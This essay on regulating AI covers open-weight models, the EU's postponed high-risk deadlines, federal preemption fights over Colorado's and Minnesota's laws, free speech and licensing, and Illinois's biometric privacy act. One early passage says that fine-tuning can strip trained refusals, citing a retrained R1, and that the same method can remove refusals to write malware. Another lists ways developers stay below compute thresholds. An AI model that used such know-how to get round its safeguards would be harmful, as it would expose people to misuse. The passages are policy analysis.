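All of these rules could be enforced more strictly, but a rule that depends on taking back an open-weight model could not, because deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Refusals that the developer trained into the model are also easy to remove. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can remove safeguards inside a model, although controls outside it may survive. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app, but people could still download the weights of its R1 model. The next month, the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 retrained to answer questions that Chinese censorship discourages. Most people outside China would welcome that change, but similar methods can remove a refusal to write malware.

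In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still only months behind. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model three months behind the frontier can handle tasks a little over half as long as a frontier model can, and a model six months behind about a third as long. A government that controls access to closed models therefore gains a few months before similarly capable models are free to download.

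Open weights do much less damage to rules about what a known organization may do. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers still has a license, patients and a malpractice insurer. A law that requires a physician to approve each prescription applies wherever the model came from. Open weights mainly help people who are never inspected, such as criminals.

### Europe's postponed deadlines

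Even when people obey a rule, the government that made it can undo it, often because of competition with other jurisdictions. If one country regulates strictly, its companies complain that rivals elsewhere do not face the same costs, and its government worries that investment will move abroad.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI are the largest case so far. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, in a package meant to make European business more competitive, and negotiators agreed on new dates in May 2026:

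| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Competition was only part of the reason for postponing the rules. The European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards for compliance, so many firms would have faced duties without knowing how to meet them. Even a government with no foreign rivals might have delayed the rules.

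The EU left its existing bans in force and added two more in the same package. That fits the competitive explanation, because competition erodes a restriction most when many firms would profit from the restricted use. The high-risk duties would have cost thousands of companies money, while few respectable companies wanted to sell social scores or fake nude pictures.

### Washington against the states

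Preemption means a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones, and it threatened to withhold broadband funding. The White House said it would spare laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

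An executive order cannot cancel a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Congress had already declined to block state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

The administration's first target was Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 requiring developers of AI for decisions such as hiring, lending and housing to disclose and reduce risks. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive American statute on algorithmic discrimination. Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Three days later, a magistrate judge barred the state from penalizing violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

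Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado's own attorney general had joined the motion behind the order, though some accounts describe it as a court blocking the law. A much weaker replacement became law on May 14, as McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes. It dropped many of the provisions xAI had challenged, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The original law never took effect, and no court decided whether it was constitutional.

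Federal pressure probably sped up a retreat that Colorado had already begun. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that months before Trump's order, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 because they could not agree on how to fix it. EPIC adds that Governor Jared Polis had publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on laws like Colorado's.

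As of early December 2026, no general federal law appears to override state AI rules, but several proposals would:

- The Federal Trade Commission sought comments until July 31 on a policy that would treat some state requirements to alter a model's truthful outputs as conflicting with federal law on deception (Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026)).
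- A House draft from June would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).
- A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws while giving Washington the power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The House draft targets state limits on training, so it might push states toward regulating use instead. The Senate draft could lead to stricter or weaker rules than most states have, depending on how often officials used their power. The threats have not discouraged state legislators, who had introduced more AI bills by June than in the previous year, according to ABC News.

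### Free speech and licensing

A company can also ask a court to strike down a restriction. In the United States, the most promising argument is often free speech. A court could see a license requirement for releasing an AI model as a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until the government gives permission, and judges are very suspicious of such rules.

The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program and argued that the rule restrained his speech. A federal court agreed that his source code was speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The government loosened its rules before the case reached the Supreme Court, so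 the question of whether code is speech remains open.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say they think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which are closer to object code. They also think courts would probably accept a licensing system for releasing models if it had proper procedures, such as prompt decisions and a right of appeal. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

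Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to restrict dangerous AI, so a company's lawyers might be less confident than he is about licensing. But the contrast with research is convincing, because a scientific paper is plainly speech, while a service that answers customers' requests is partly a machine. In this respect, a limit on deployment is easier to defend in court than a limit on what researchers may publish. Mark and Scher also warn that an agency would need new authority from Congress, and that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

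A lawsuit may undo Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture of someone. The ban took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days earlier, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and is too broad. The Justice Department supported the company, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

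On September 4, the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after it passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. The ruling did not address whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed.

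### When an organization cannot stop

A restriction is hard to enforce once people depend on the system it covers, even if nobody challenges it. An organization that adopts AI may let experienced staff leave, shut down its old software and redesign its work around the new system. Each step saves money and makes stopping more expensive. If a government then restricts the system, it has to allow time to switch, and the organization has good reasons to ask for more time.

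In February 2023, Germany's highest court ruled on two similar laws about automated analysis of police data. It found that both violated the constitution because they let the police combine and search people's data with too few limits. In Hamburg, where the police had not started using such software, the court voided the provision immediately. In Hesse, where the police had used a Palantir system since 2017, it let them continue under temporary conditions until the end of September. Hesse's legislature revised the law that summer, and the police kept the system.

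The court found the same kind of fault in two laws on the same day, but the Hesse police, who were already using the software, got the gentler remedy. The temporary conditions did narrow what they could do, and one pair of cases cannot show how much dependence matters in general. The Pentagon needed more than six months to stop using Claude, even though it had ordered the removal itself.

Governments can reduce dependence on AI by acting early or by making companies prepare to stop using it. Since January 2025, the EU has required banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for the technology suppliers behind their critical functions. A similar condition for AI in hospitals or tax offices would be more convincing if the organization also had to practice working without the system, because a plan to return to the old method is of little use if nobody remembers how it worked.

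### Many users or few developers

All of this might seem to favor limits on training, since about a dozen frontier developers are easier to watch than a billion users. But the number of people a regulator has to watch is only part of what makes a rule enforceable:

| | Limits on use | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Millions of people and firms | About a dozen frontier developers |
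| Who can enforce the rule today | Licensing boards, safety inspectors, insurers and courts | A few bodies, most of them new |
| Common ways around it | VPNs, personal accounts, open-weight models, help from another agency | Staying below a computing threshold, or training in another country |
| Effect of one violation | Usually harm to a few people | Possibly a new model that many others can use |

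Existing institutions can do a lot to restrict AI use without a new AI law. A medical board can suspend a physician, and a motor vehicle department can take a car off the road. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A business whose insurer adopts them has to pay for such harm itself, which may make it more cautious than a regulator could.

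Courts can also apply existing laws to AI products. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI under their laws on unfair and deceptive business practices. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, they allege, but have not yet proved, that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. A general consumer law is harder to preempt than a statute specific to AI, because repealing it would also remove protections against dishonest businesses in other industries.

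Limits on training have few such institutions behind them, and they have been no harder to reverse than restrictions on use. Ansari compares three systems based on training computation. The EU's is in force, the British one is not yet law, and on his first day back in office President Trump revoked the order that created the American one. Ansari also cites four ways a developer can stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model it already has, or letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

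The strongest argument for limits on training is in the last row of the table. A limit on training needs nearly perfect compliance from very few companies, because one developer out of twelve can ignore it and advance the frontier alone. Many limits on use still work when some people cheat. If a tenth of clinics ignore a rule on AI prescriptions, patients at the other clinics are still protected. Limits meant to prevent misuse are an exception, since one determined attacker with an unrestricted model may be enough to cause a disaster.

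### What makes a restriction last

People who design restrictions on use often rely on licensed professions, visible products or a party that someone can sue. Regulators can find license holders and revoke their licenses, which makes offenders easy to punish but does not always deter them. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Such mistakes are unusually visible because opposing lawyers and judges check citations. Yet by late 2025, a public database listed hundreds of similar filings from around the world.

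The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is a better test because it has survived for a long time. It requires private companies to get people's written consent before collecting their fingerprints or face scans. The Act is older than the deep learning behind modern facial recognition, and it has changed what companies sell. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Act, and in 2021 it shut down the system that recognized people in photographs. Clearview AI, which built a search engine for faces from pictures on the internet, agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private companies across the United States. Sony does not sell its robot dog in Illinois because the dog recognizes faces.

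The Act gives many people a reason to sue wealthy companies. Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional, without proving any further injury. Lawyers look for violations because they share in the settlements. Neither licensing nor visibility explains the Act's success, since it covers no particular profession and the scanning it restricts is often invisible.

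A law restricting AI use is also harder to abandon when private individuals can sue to enforce it. Only the attorney general could enforce Colorado's original AI law, so xAI needed just one official's agreement to pause it. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company would have to settle with every person it had scanned or persuade the legislature to change the law.

Clearview challenged Illinois's requirement that companies get consent before collecting biometric data. It argued that its face scans were protected speech, but a state judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that damages could accumulate with every scan. The hamburger chain White Castle estimated that scanning its employees' fingerprints could cost it $17 billion under that ruling. The next year, legislators limited each person to one award. The consent requirement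 survived, but the change suggests that a penalty can be large enough to endanger the rule it enforces.

The Act also exempts government agencies, and so avoids a powerful opponent. The city bans on facial recognition restrict the police, who can lobby against a ban and are best placed to hide violations. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020 and lifted much of it in July 2022, when crime was rising.

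Minnesota's nudification ban has lasted only four months, but it has some of the same strengths. Its targets include companies with money, and victims often discover the pictures. If the state punished only one violation in 1,000, the expected penalty would still be $500 per violation, far more than a company could charge for a picture. The ban will do least to stop someone who runs an open-weight image model at home, because that person has bought nothing from a company the state could fine.
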